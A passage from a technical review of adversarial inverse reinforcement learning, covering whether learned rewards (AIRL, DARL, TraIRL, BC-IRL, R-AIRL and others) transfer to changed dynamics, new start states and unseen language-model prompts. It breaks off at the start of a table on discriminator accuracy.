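where E averages over the next states that the training environment produces. This is the true reward shaped with the potential V, and the old dynamics are inside the average. An unrestricted f therefore learns a reward of the kind in the table's last column.

A shaped version of the true reward is good enough for imitation in the original environment. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that any shaped version gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward. A learner only needs these differences to improve, so it doesn't have to recover the true reward itself.

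Engineers often clone the expert first and then continue with adversarial training, but the cloned policy usually gets worse at the start of the second phase. According to the analysis in the CoPT-AIL paper, this happens because cloning makes the initial policy good but leaves the initial reward random, and that reward misdirects the early updates. CoPT-AIL therefore uses one round of cloning to initialise both the policy, as π_BC, and the reward, as log π_BC(a|s).

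With N demonstrations and K updates, the part of CoPT-AIL's bound due to the initial reward shrinks in proportion to 1/(KN). It also contains a factor that weakens the guarantee if the cloned policy visits states the expert seldom visits. On eight simulated control tasks, with three runs each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as earlier methods, and on four of them it approached expert performance with far fewer interactions. Pretraining only the policy made little difference compared with no pretraining. However, a log-probability that makes a good initial reward in the original environment is what AIRL has to avoid in a reward meant for a changed environment.

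### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The discriminator now also receives the next state. The function h can represent the shaping, and g, which does not take the action as input, has to account for the rest. Under the conditions described below, the best solution is g = r and h = V, each up to a constant. After training, g is the reward to reuse.

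If g could also see the action, the split would achieve little. Part of the shaping could move from h into g, for example

g(s, a) = r(s) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), with h(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The sum f is the same for every Φ, so the discriminator's loss is no lower for the version that transfers. Feeding the next state to an unrestricted network wouldn't help either. In a deterministic environment, an action taken from a given state always leads to the same next state, so the network could fit the data equally well by attaching the value to the action or to the next state.

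Discarding h is optional in theory. Because h is evaluated at the state the agent actually reaches, keeping it would leave the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, even if its values were badly wrong. A wrong h could still slow down learning.

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. Their Theorem 5.2 states that a reward r′(s, a, s′) that is disentangled from all dynamics can depend only on the current state. As stated, the theorem is false, because the shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state and is disentangled from all dynamics. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, also describe the 1999 result as showing that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every environment. The proof of Theorem 5.2 relies on the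 three-state example with the reward stored by action. That example shows that a reward that depends on the action can fail, but it doesn't rule out one that depends on the next state.

A narrower version of the theorem does hold, for rewards r′(s, a) that don't depend on the next state. If all actions have the same effect under some dynamics, a true reward that depends only on the state makes every action equally good. A disentangled r′ must do the same, and since every action leads to the same future, it must assign them all the same immediate reward, which means r′ can't depend on the action.

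### What a state-only reward needs

Restricting g to the state is not enough to guarantee this. Theorem 5.1 of the same paper also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. No function of the state can represent a penalty for large torques, for example. When the assumption holds, the theorem states that a state-only reward that produces the expert's policy in one suitable environment equals the true reward up to a constant, and so works under any dynamics.

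The proof starts with two state-only rewards that lead to the same policy in the training environment. They can differ only by a shaping term. Neither reward depends on the action, so the shaping term can't either, and all states reachable in one step from a given state must have the same potential. Two states count as linked if some state can reach both in one step. The theorem requires chains of links to connect all the states, a condition the paper calls decomposability. The potential is then the same everywhere, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

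The corridor satisfies this condition because the agent can wait. From cell 3 it can reach cells 2, 3 and 4, which links them, and the chain continues in both directions. If the agent had to step left or right every time, it would alternate between odd and even cells, and no link would connect the two groups. A potential of 2 in even cells and 0 in odd ones, with γ = 0.9, would then add 1.8 to the reward in every odd cell and subtract 2 in every even cell. The reward would still depend only on the state. While the agent has to alternate, the two amounts cancel and the best policy stays the same. If a change in the dynamics lets it wait, it can get 1.8 per step by standing still in cell 3, while the reward at the goal in cell 6 is 1 − 2 = −1.

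The proof also requires deterministic dynamics, an assumption that Theorem 5.1 omits but the paper's theorem about AIRL includes. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example that shows why. Its environment has two states, 0 and 1, and the next state is 0 with 75% probability whatever the agent does. Either state can lead to both, so they are linked. The true reward is 1 in state 1. Since actions have no effect, an expert with an entropy bonus acts at random, and a reward of −1 in state 1 explains this behaviour just as well. That reward depends only on the state and produces the right policy here, but in any environment where the agent has some control over the next state, it would teach the agent to avoid state 1 instead of seeking it.

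### The transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in a single state. The state-only version recovered this reward, and a policy trained on it after they changed the dynamics was optimal. The version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward, and policies trained on it under the new dynamics did only slightly better than random ones.

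Two larger tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going round the left side of a wall, and at test time the researchers moved the wall so that the only way was round the right. In the second, a four-legged robot (the "ant") learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the changed environment. The table gives average true returns over five runs.

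| What carried over to the changed environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one, while the state-action reward encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. On the ant, the state-only reward reached about 41% of the true reward's score, but the policy had learned a new way of moving, in which the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs.

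AIRL's two versions differ only in the inputs to g, so comparing them isolates the effect of those inputs. Some of the success may also depend on g being linear in these tests, which makes it far simpler than a typical discriminator. A linear function suits a task like running forward if the reward is roughly proportional to speed. An older method that scores whole trajectories still did poorly with the state-only restriction, scoring −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 on the ant, but it had learned poorly even in the original tasks. The last row of the table shows results for GAIL's policy, not for its discriminator used as a frozen reward.

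### How many environments does it take to identify a reward?

AIRL gets round the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues asked how much ambiguity remains without this assumption, even for someone who knows the expert's policy exactly. For an expert with an entropy bonus of weight 1, they prove that one can choose any function v of the state, and the reward

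r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

will have π_E as its optimal policy and v as its value function. Choosing v = 0 gives AIRL's unrestricted reward, and choosing the expert's real value function gives the true reward. The policy doesn't reveal which v is right.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The corridor has 9 cells and 3 actions, so there are 27 reward values to find, one for each action in each cell. The policy's three probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so it gives only 18 independent numbers. The remaining 9 unknowns are the free values of v.

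A second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues show that a reward can be identified up to a constant from the behaviour of two experts who share it, if their dynamics are different enough or if they discount the future differently. In the three-state example, an expert in the swapped environment would choose b. This rules out the reward stored by action, under which an expert would choose a in both environments.

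Two environments may still leave some ambiguity. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping the reward in each environment, perhaps with different potentials, can produce the same new reward. This happens in the three-state example. If A and B have a potential of 1 and S has a potential of 0, shaping adds 1 to each action at S and subtracts 1 from each return in both environments. Demonstrations from these environments therefore can't distinguish the shaped reward from the true one. But the difference matters in a third environment, where action a leaves the agent at S and action b leads to A. Under the true reward, two steps of idling at S earn 0 and a trip to A and back earns 1, while under the shaped reward idling earns 2 and the trip still earns 1.

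*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this setting with two experts and derives a rank condition on the two sets of dynamics. The condition tests whether constants are the only reward changes that shaping can produce in both environments.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that such a test assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if its optimal policy loses at most ε under the true reward in each of them. They show that a reward can fit both experts almost perfectly and still transfer badly. Their example adds a second environment to the two-state one, in which the next state is 0 with probability 25%, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises that probability by a small amount β. Any β above zero satisfies the rank condition.

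With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, because it slightly prefers to avoid state 0. Under the reversed reward, it would do so 50.2% of the time. Distinguishing the two with reasonable confidence would take roughly 50,000 recorded visits to that state. With fewer visits, an algorithm could easily learn the reversed reward, and in a new environment where the agent can stay in state 1, that reward would lead the agent to leave.

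An alternative to the yes-or-no rank condition is to measure how different two environments are. The reward changes that shaping can produce in an environment form a flat subspace, like a plane in a room. Principal angles extend the angle between two planes to more dimensions. The smallest principal angle between two environments is always zero, because a constant can be added to the reward in both, so the relevant measure is the second smallest. If that angle is large enough, a reward under which the experts in both environments are nearly optimal transfers to any dynamics. A single expert can be enough if the largest principal angle between the old and new environments is small.

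Demonstrations from very different environments are the most useful for broad transfer, while a reward learned in one environment is safest in others that closely resemble it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on these results and constructs sets of test environments with chosen angles between them. The theory covers finite numbers of states and actions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested it on a grid. For a robot with continuous states, there is no comparably simple way to calculate the angles.

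### Hiding the dynamics from the discriminator

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) aims to learn a transferable reward that can still depend on the action. Its method, DARL, compresses the state and the action into separate codes and gives the discriminator only those codes. A penalty trains the codes to carry as little information as possible about the next state, so that the discriminator can't predict where an action leads and include shaping in that action's reward.

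The three-state example shows why this could work. The difference between a and b predicts whether A or B comes next, so the penalty removes it, and the reward can't depend on the choice at S. The next state is S after both A and B, so the code can keep the difference between them. A real robot is a harder case, because its present position and speed largely determine the next ones, and a strong enough penalty would remove the state from the code. Luo and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to the penalty's strength, and that too strong a penalty removed useful information.

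DARL also addresses forgetting by the discriminator. Luo and colleagues saved the discriminators from a GAIL run on the half-cheetah and tested them on behaviour from a separate learner trained on the true reward. The late discriminators gave higher rewards to that learner's poor early behaviour than to its good later behaviour. DARL therefore saves a discriminator every 5 of its 500 iterations and averages their rewards.

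To test transfer, the researchers varied gravity between about half and nearly twice its normal strength and trained new policies on each frozen reward. They then measured how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether a policy update was an improvement. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state only | GAIL | GAIL with stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
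| Half-cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

DARL's policies learned about as well as policies trained on the true reward, while none of the other frozen rewards trained a useful policy. State-only AIRL did much worse here than in the tests by Fu and colleagues. A reward free of shaping can still be affected by forgetting, and the AIRL reward here came from the final discriminator alone. One caution is that each column of the table covers only the policies trained on that column's reward.

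In an ablation on the half-cheetah, DARL without the penalty could still train a policy under normal gravity but learned nothing under changed gravity. This is good evidence that hiding the next state matters for transfer.

The averaging is harder to assess. DARL averages −log(1 − D). For the two speed discriminators in the previous section, that average would be 10.25 at speed 0, 0.97 at the expert's speed of 2 and 5.25 at speed 3, so the expert's own speed would get the lowest reward. DARL may have avoided this problem because all four of its tasks reward running forward. If the learners mostly approached the expert's speed from below, nearly all the saved discriminators would have given more reward for going faster, as the true reward does. A task with a target speed would be a stricter test of the averaging.

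### Training across many dynamics

Another approach exposes the discriminator to different dynamics during training. In *ADAIL*, Lu and Tompson (2020) collected 16 demonstrations in one environment and let the learner practise in many others, with different gravity and friction. An ordinary discriminator could then recognise the learner by the unfamiliar physics rather than by its behaviour. To prevent this, they added a second output that predicts the physical parameters, and reversed its training signal in the layers it shares with the discriminator, so that those layers learn features from which the parameters are hard to predict.

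On the hopper, this raised the average return across environments from about 2,160 to 2,454. The standard deviations across environments, 612 and 431, were larger than the gain, so the evidence for the reversal itself is modest.

The rest of ADAIL concerns the policy, which receives an estimate of the current physical parameters and adjusts its actions. In a pole-balancing task, the researchers reversed the direction of the force that each action applied, much like the swap of a and b. ADAIL did equally well in both directions, whereas GAIL trained across the same range of forces failed when the force was reversed. This shows that an adaptable policy can transfer. The discriminator kept training throughout, so the results don't show that it would work as a frozen reward.

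*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) presents TraIRL, a method that learns a reward from two versions of a task, freezes it, and uses it to train a new policy in a third version without demonstrations. TraIRL takes 50 demonstrations from each of the first two versions and trains one encoder to compress the states of both into a shared code. A discriminator compares the expert's codes with the learner's, and a separate small network learns a reward from the discriminator's output. The reward depends only on the code.

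The table shows the true returns for the half-cheetah. The first three rows come from an experiment in which the reward was learned from only one version.

| Source of the reward | Rear leg disabled | Front leg disabled | No leg disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear leg disabled | 4,867 | 533 | 3,159 |
| Front leg disabled | 832 | 5,319 | 3,352 |
| No leg disabled | 2,684 | 3,018 | 6,212 |
| Both disabled versions | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
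| Expert | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

A reward learned from one disabled version of the half-cheetah worked well in that version and poorly in others, even though it depended only on the state. Gui and Doshi attribute this to the objective, which matches the states an expert visits. An expert with a disabled rear leg visits different states from one with a disabled front leg, even if both are trying to run. When the reward was learned from both disabled versions, it trained a healthy half-cheetah to about 91% of the expert's return. The best of three earlier transfer methods reached a return of 4,513.

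That lead depends on the weight of the gradient penalty on the discriminator, which was 10 in the main experiment. With weights of 1, 5 and 100, the return in the target version fell to 3,228, 3,989 and 150. A weight of 1 produced the highest returns in both source environments, so an engineer who could measure success only there would have chosen 1 instead of 10.

In a more ambitious test, Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a robot arm feeding a person and used it to train the arm to scratch an itch. The learned reward alone gave an average return of −20.1. When they added a bonus for reaching the goal, the return rose to −3.8, close to the expert's −1.2. The bonus specifies the new task, so it isn't reward shaping in the sense of Ng, Harada and Russell, although Gui and Doshi call it that.

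Gui and Doshi also built a case in which the method should fail. One source ant had legs 0 and 1 disabled and the other had legs 0 and 3 disabled, so leg 0 never worked in any demonstration. In the target ant, only leg 0 worked. The policy trained on the transferred reward had a return of about 152, and the three earlier methods had returns between 131 and 169, compared with the expert's 1,655. Retraining the encoder on a single demonstration from the target, with the reward network fixed, raised the return to 1,397.

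## Does the learned reward guide agents from states no demonstration covers?

A learned reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same and only the starting point or the goal changes. Suppose every demonstration shows a robot arm reaching for a cup on the left half of a table, and the cup is later placed on the right. The joints respond as before, so AIRL's separation of the reward from the dynamics doesn't help. The arm needs a reward with sensible values in states that no expert visited.

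An objective that separates the expert from the learner gives a network little reason to produce such values. If the learner visits a state and the expert never does, the ideal discriminator outputs 0 there, whether the state is one step from the goal or a hundred. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the older framework behind AIRL, has the same weakness. It minimises

log Z − (average total reward of the expert's trajectories)

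where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories. Each update raises the reward along the demonstrations and lowers it along other trajectories that currently score well. Nothing in the formula refers to a goal.

Suppose four experts walk from the corners of a square to a goal at its centre, (0, 0). The point (2, 2) is on a demonstrated path, 2.8 units from the goal, while (1, 0) is 1 unit from the goal but on no path. A reward for progress towards the goal would be higher at (1, 0), but a reward learned by separating expert states from the agent's will usually be higher at (2, 2). The high values of the learned reward then form an X along the four paths. Szot and colleagues found this shape when they plotted AIRL's reward for such a task.

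### Wrong rewards and slow rewards

An agent that starts at (3, 0) is well away from the paths. If the reward is equally high all along the X, the agent can maximise it by walking to the nearest path, at (1.5, 1.5), and staying there. This reward is wrong because it doesn't require the agent to reach the goal.

The reward may instead be highest at the centre, where the paths cross, and almost flat everywhere off the X. The best policy then does go to the goal, but an untrained agent at (3, 0) gets nearly the same reward whichever way it moves. This makes the reward hard to learn from, but more training can eventually overcome that problem, whereas it can't correct a wrong reward.

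In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse flat rewards for language models, meaning rewards that vary little across the outputs the initial policy is likely to produce. If V is the variance of the reward across these outputs, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

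Ranking outputs correctly doesn't prevent the problem. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, Razin and colleagues prove that a reward that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can train the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. They also show that the same reward can vary a lot across one policy's outputs and hardly at all across another's. Their theorems cover single responses to prompts, not robots that act over many steps, so they only suggest what may happen in navigation.

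### Training the reward through the policy

BC-IRL, the method of Szot and colleagues, judges a reward by the policy it trains. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and compute the learned reward of every state it visits.
2. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them.
3. Measure the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's in the recorded states.
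4. Work out how a small change in each reward would have altered that difference, and adjust the reward network to reduce it.

The last step differentiates through the policy update. If L is the squared difference and θ′ stands for the updated policy's parameters, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂R = ∂L/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂R

In a one-dimensional example, the expert moves by +1 and the learner's average move is 0. The learner tries +0.5, which leads to state A, and −0.5, which leads to state B. With a learning rate of 1 and normally distributed moves of variance 1, the policy update sets the average move to 0.25 × (R(A) − R(B)). Both rewards start at 0, so the average stays at 0 and L is (0 − 1)² = 1. The derivative of L is −0.5 with respect to R(A) and +0.5 with respect to R(B). A gradient step of size 1 therefore raises R(A) to 0.5 and lowers R(B) to −0.5, and the next policy update moves the average to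 0.25, closer to the expert's move.

The expert visited neither A nor B, so a discriminator would lower its output in both. BC-IRL raises the reward in A because A lies in the direction the expert would have gone.

This has a limit, because the squared difference covers only the recorded states. If the policy had separate parameters for each state, a state's reward would get no training signal unless the learner reached that state by passing through a recorded one. In practice, the policy is a neural network that shares its parameters across states, so exploration elsewhere also affects its actions in the recorded states. The reward's quality far from the demonstrations still depends on how the two networks generalise.

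For speed, Szot and colleagues make only one policy update per reward update and keep the policy from round to round. The method needs a reinforcement learning algorithm whose policy update depends directly on the reward, which rules out algorithms that improve the policy through learned value estimates.

### Four demonstrations and new starting points

Their simplest experiment resembles the X example. A point has five steps to reach the centre of a plane, and there are four demonstrations. After learning a reward, the researchers froze it and trained new policies for 5 million steps, first from the original starting region and then from a region that didn't overlap with it. The table gives the final squared distance to the goal, averaged over three runs.

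| Policy | BC-IRL | AIRL | Exact maximum entropy | f-IRL | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alongside the reward | 0.03 | 0.08 | – | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| New policy, original starts | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 2.07 ± 0.09 |
| New policy, new starts | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.53 ± 0.78 | 0.36 ± 0.62 | 1.04 ± 0.15 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

The last three methods are other forms of maximum-entropy learning. The exact version calculates Z by dividing the plane into a grid, and doesn't train a policy while it learns the reward. Guided cost learning estimates Z from the learner's samples. f-IRL adjusts the reward to reduce a divergence between the states the expert visits and the states the learner visits.

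A new policy trained on guided cost learning's final reward ended far from the goal even when it began from the original starts, although the method's original policy had reached the goal exactly. The new starts therefore don't explain the failure, which is the relearning failure seen with other frozen rewards. f-IRL's reward is a better example of one that doesn't extend to new states, since a new policy trained on it did well from the original starts and badly from the new ones.

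AIRL's result is harder to interpret because its error is so wide. Szot and colleagues call the ± figures standard errors, but the standard error of numbers that are never negative can't exceed their mean, so AIRL's 0.78 and the exact method's 0.62 are probably standard deviations. If they describe the spread across the three runs, two of the exact method's runs must have ended almost at the goal and the third about 1.08 away. AIRL's figures would fit two runs at 0.08 and one at 1.43. BC-IRL's lead over both methods may therefore be due to one bad run of each, which would make BC-IRL more reliable rather than more accurate in every run.

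A longer run indicates that AIRL failed in this task mostly because the agent learned slowly from its reward. When Szot and colleagues trained an agent on that reward from the new starts for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the final squared distance fell to 0.08, the same as from the original starts. They explain that all four demonstrations end at the goal, so the reward is high there, and an agent that explores for long enough will find it. The reward still had a small error, as it peaked 0.04 from the centre, compared with 0.02 for BC-IRL.

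BC-IRL's result was much weaker on a second version of the task, which put an obstacle between the agent and the goal and used 100 demonstrations of 50 steps. The policy trained alongside its reward ended at 0.08, but new policies ended at 0.62 ± 0.60 from the original starts and 0.79 ± 0.65 from new ones. From the new starts, the exact maximum-entropy reward gave 0.83 ± 0.01, about the same as BC-IRL's, and AIRL's gave 1.42. The new policies trained for only a third as many steps as reward learning, and a longer run might have narrowed the gaps.

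Szot and colleagues also tried two hand-written rewards on the obstacle task. The first rewarded only reaching the goal, and policies trained on it came no closer to the goal. That reward describes the task correctly but is hard to learn from. The second rewarded each reduction in distance to the goal, and it trained better policies than BC-IRL's reward did. If an engineer can write a measure of progress, learning a reward from demonstrations may be unnecessary.

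### A robot arm reaching for new goals

In a larger test, a simulated arm with seven joints had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20 cm sides. The researchers then drew targets from larger cubes and compared training a new policy on the frozen reward with using the old policy unchanged. The table gives success rates for both.

| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | GAIL policy | Cloned policy |
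|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 37% | 35% |

In the 40 cm cube, which has eight times the volume of the original, new policies trained with AIRL's reward succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 57% for AIRL's own policy. So a reward learned by separation can extend well beyond the demonstrations. But in the 55 cm cube, which has about 21 times the original volume, AIRL's reward did no better than its policy, and BC-IRL's reward did about twice as well as either. The results were almost the same when the researchers tested only on targets outside the original cube, with 78% for BC-IRL's reward and 34% for AIRL's.

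These averages also come from three runs, and BC-IRL's 76% has an error of 16 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives AIRL's figure for the same setting as 38% instead of 34%. The difference between AIRL and BC-IRL is too large for these two problems to explain. More demonstrations from the original cube didn't help AIRL, whose success rate in the largest cube was 42% with five demonstrations and 38% with 100.

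Szot and colleagues don't report a longer run for the arm, so AIRL's 34% could reflect either a wrong reward or slow learning. Another of their results favours slow learning, at least in the easier settings. When they continued training the old policy on AIRL's frozen reward, with only new targets, it succeeded 5% of the time in the 25 cm cube, compared with 100% for a policy trained from scratch. The reward and task were the same, and so was the best possible policy, so the 5% must come from the training process. An already trained policy may vary its actions so little that the reward hardly changes, as in the analysis by Razin and colleagues, although Szot and colleagues don't test this explanation. BC-IRL's reward worked about equally well with both starting policies.

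A third task, in which a three-fingered robot moves its fingertips to set positions, adds little evidence about generalisation. With one demonstration, BC-IRL's error from new starts was about 0.006 and AIRL's was about 0.012. But AIRL's error was already 0.005 larger in the original setting, so most of the gap existed before the starts changed.

### Learning how far along the task is

If every demonstration of a task ends in success, a state near the end of a recording is closer to success than one near the beginning. Labelling states only as expert or learner omits this information. In *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021) train a network f to predict this progress. For an expert's state k steps before the goal, the target is 0.95^k, which is 1 at the goal, 0.60 ten steps earlier and 0.36 twenty steps earlier. For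 every state the learner visits, the target is 0.

The zero targets mean that the method still contains a discriminator. If p is the progress value of a state, the squared-error loss there is ρ_E(f − p)² + ρ_π f², and the best output is

f = p × ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) = p × D*

In a state that only the learner visits, the ideal f is therefore 0, as is the ideal D. Better rewards in new states must come from how the network generalises before it fits the learner's data perfectly. Lee and colleagues argue that predicting progress forces the network to use features relevant to the task, because details such as lighting may identify the expert but don't help predict how many steps remain.

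The reward for moving from s to s′ is

f(s′) − f(s) − λU(s′)

where U is the disagreement between five copies of the network and λ sets the size of this penalty. The penalty discourages the agent from seeking out states where f may be too high. Without the penalty and discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to f at the last state minus f at the first. Waiting earns nothing under a fixed f, unlike in the corridor, where an agent could collect D's output at every step by standing still.

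Lee and colleagues tested new starts and goals by demonstrating only some of the possible combinations and training the learner on all of them. In a grid of four rooms, with only 25% of the combinations demonstrated, their proximity method succeeded almost every time after 2 million steps. Cloning succeeded about 60% of the time and GAIL about 30%, even though both also had the expert's actions, which the proximity method doesn't use.

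In another test, a robot arm had to pick up a block whose position varied 1.75 times as much as in the demonstrations. With a discriminator that took only states as input, the success rate was 1.4%. Spectral normalisation raised this to 14.6%, and the proximity method reached 75.5%. In this task, changing what the network predicts helped far more than making its output smoother.

The results were less consistent on other tasks. When a four-legged robot had to walk to a target from disturbed starting poses, the method succeeded 35% of the time. Other methods that learn without actions succeeded at most 7% of the time, but cloning and GAIL did better than 35%. When a robot hand had to rotate a block, the difference-based reward performed poorly, and the method worked only after the researchers changed the reward to log f − log(1 − f), which is usually negative and so gives the agent a reason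 to finish early.

These experiments test a different ability from the BC-IRL experiments. Lee and colleagues kept updating f while the learner practised from the new starts, and the learner failed when they stopped the updates. The results are good evidence that the progress target helps a reward to guide the learner in uncovered states when the two are trained together, but they don't show that a finished f could train a new policy. The method also assumes the task has an end point, so it wouldn't suit a robot that should keep running.

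Researchers still test generalisation by reducing coverage. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* varies the share of maze scenarios in its demonstrations from 25% to 100%, because moving the goal at random would change the task. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) instead relies on a plot of its discriminator's reward, which appears to extend well to states missing from the expert's data. A plot can show an X shape or a flat region in the reward, but not how long a policy would take to learn from it.

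### Ranking answers to unseen problems

For a language model, each new prompt is a new start state. An engineer can test a learned reward on a new prompt without training anything, by having the model write several answers and selecting the one with the highest reward.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents R-AIRL, a method that learns such a reward from worked solutions. The researchers tested it on school arithmetic, medical questions and a broad set of exam questions, using three language models and three versions of the reward that differ in how many words they score. For each held-out problem, they compared the highest-scoring of 16 answers with a random one. The highest-scoring answer was correct more often in 26 of the 27 combinations of question set, model and reward version. The median gain was 2.5 percentage points,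 and the largest was 17.4, for a poorly trained model that solved 38.4% of the arithmetic problems by itself.

Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward, is a stronger baseline than a random choice. On 16 answers from models trained by cloning, it beat the learned reward in 13 of 18 combinations. Weighting each vote by its reward beat plain voting in 15 of the 18, and by 0.8 points on average across all 18. The reward is more useful when there are few answers. With only two, voting can't choose between them if they differ, while the reward improved accuracy on arithmetic by 2.3 to 6.4 points.

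R-AIRL's good rankings also depend on more than separating the expert from the learner. Its discriminator counts a learner's solution as a positive example if the final answer matches the expert's, and counts deliberately corrupted expert solutions as negative. The researchers measured the effect on arithmetic with a smaller model. They calculated how often the reward scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%:

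| Discriminator's training labels | Correct solution scores higher | Problems the trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| Expert or learner | 62% | 31% |
| Also using matching answers | 77% | 56% |
| Also using all three kinds of corrupted solution | 85% | 56% |

The reward was a poor measure of unseen solutions when it was trained with only an ordinary discriminator's labels, and it correlated more with an answer's format (0.28) than with its correctness (0.18). Most of the improvement comes from the matching answers, which are close to an answer key for arithmetic problems.

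A reward that ranks answers fairly well can still be a poor one to train on. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the version of R-AIRL that scores every word ranked arithmetic solutions about as well as the version that scores only the last word (71% against 70%). These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each reward ranked its own model's solutions. But the model trained on every-word scores solved 38.4% of the problems, while the model trained on last-word scores solved 85.8%. The researchers attribute this difference to errors in the word-by-word scores, which make the reward noisy. Selecting from 16 answers is also a much weaker search than training, so it is less likely to expose the reward's largest errors.

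*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies AIRL to mathematics and programming problems, with a reward for each step of a solution. Its "expert" demonstrations are the language model's own solutions that reach the right final answer, and the discriminator learns to tell these from the model's current output. This removes most differences in style, but it requires a way to check answers during training, which ordinary imitation learning doesn't have.

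The finished reward then helps choose among 64 solutions to each new problem. It scores each solution by its worst step and adds up the scores of solutions with the same answer, so this too is a weighted vote. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 55.3% with a single solution to 61.3%. On the smallest test, which has 30 problems, the increase from 26.7% to 30.0% is one more problem solved.

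The reward also worked on solutions by a different, weaker model. On a test of 500 problems, using the reward to choose among 64 attempts at each problem raised that model's accuracy from 28.6% to 46.6%. The best of three existing reward models, which had trained on labelled steps, reached 44.2% with the same number of attempts. Most of the 18-point gain therefore comes from having 64 attempts and any reasonable way to choose among them, and the adversarially learned reward adds about 2.4 points over the best alternative.

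## How can one test whether a discriminator has learned a transferable reward?

A new policy trained on a frozen discriminator can fail because the reward is wrong, because the reward is slow to learn from, or because the policy's own training went wrong. It can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the reward. One can't tell which explanation is right from a single transfer score, but a series of tests with suitable controls can rule out most of them.

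The table lists four tests of a discriminator D, starting with the weakest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score held-out data from the expert and the learner | D has learned more than its training examples | D has overfitted, or is out of date |
| Freeze D and train a new policy from scratch | D can guide a policy without further updates | The reward is wrong or hard to learn from, or the policy's training failed |
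| Repeat with new start states or goals | D's values are useful in states no demonstration covers | D's values are useful only near the demonstrations |
| Repeat with changed dynamics | D still favours the right behaviour when it takes different actions | D rewards actions for effects they no longer have, or misjudges newly reached states |

The order of the last two tests is only a rule of thumb. Swapping the effects of a and b in the three-state example doesn't take the agent to any new states, so a reward could pass that test and still fail from a new starting state. Both tests are also hard to interpret unless D has already been used to train a new policy in the original environment.

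### Held-out data

The engineer sets some demonstrations aside before training, records fresh behaviour from the final learner afterwards, and measures D's error on each group separately. Both groups are necessary because a network that always outputs 1 would pass a test that uses only expert data, such as DiffAIL's. Failed attempts by earlier learners are a useful third group because a new policy will behave similarly at first.

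A good score here is only weak evidence of how well the policy that D trains will perform. In *TAD*, a large model learned to control a robot arm that puts objects on a plate, and it succeeded in 26.2% of trials before adversarial training. The table shows four of the training runs. The accuracies come from training, and each success rate comes from 256 trials.

| Discriminator and policy settings | Discriminator accuracy | Task success |
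|---|---|---|
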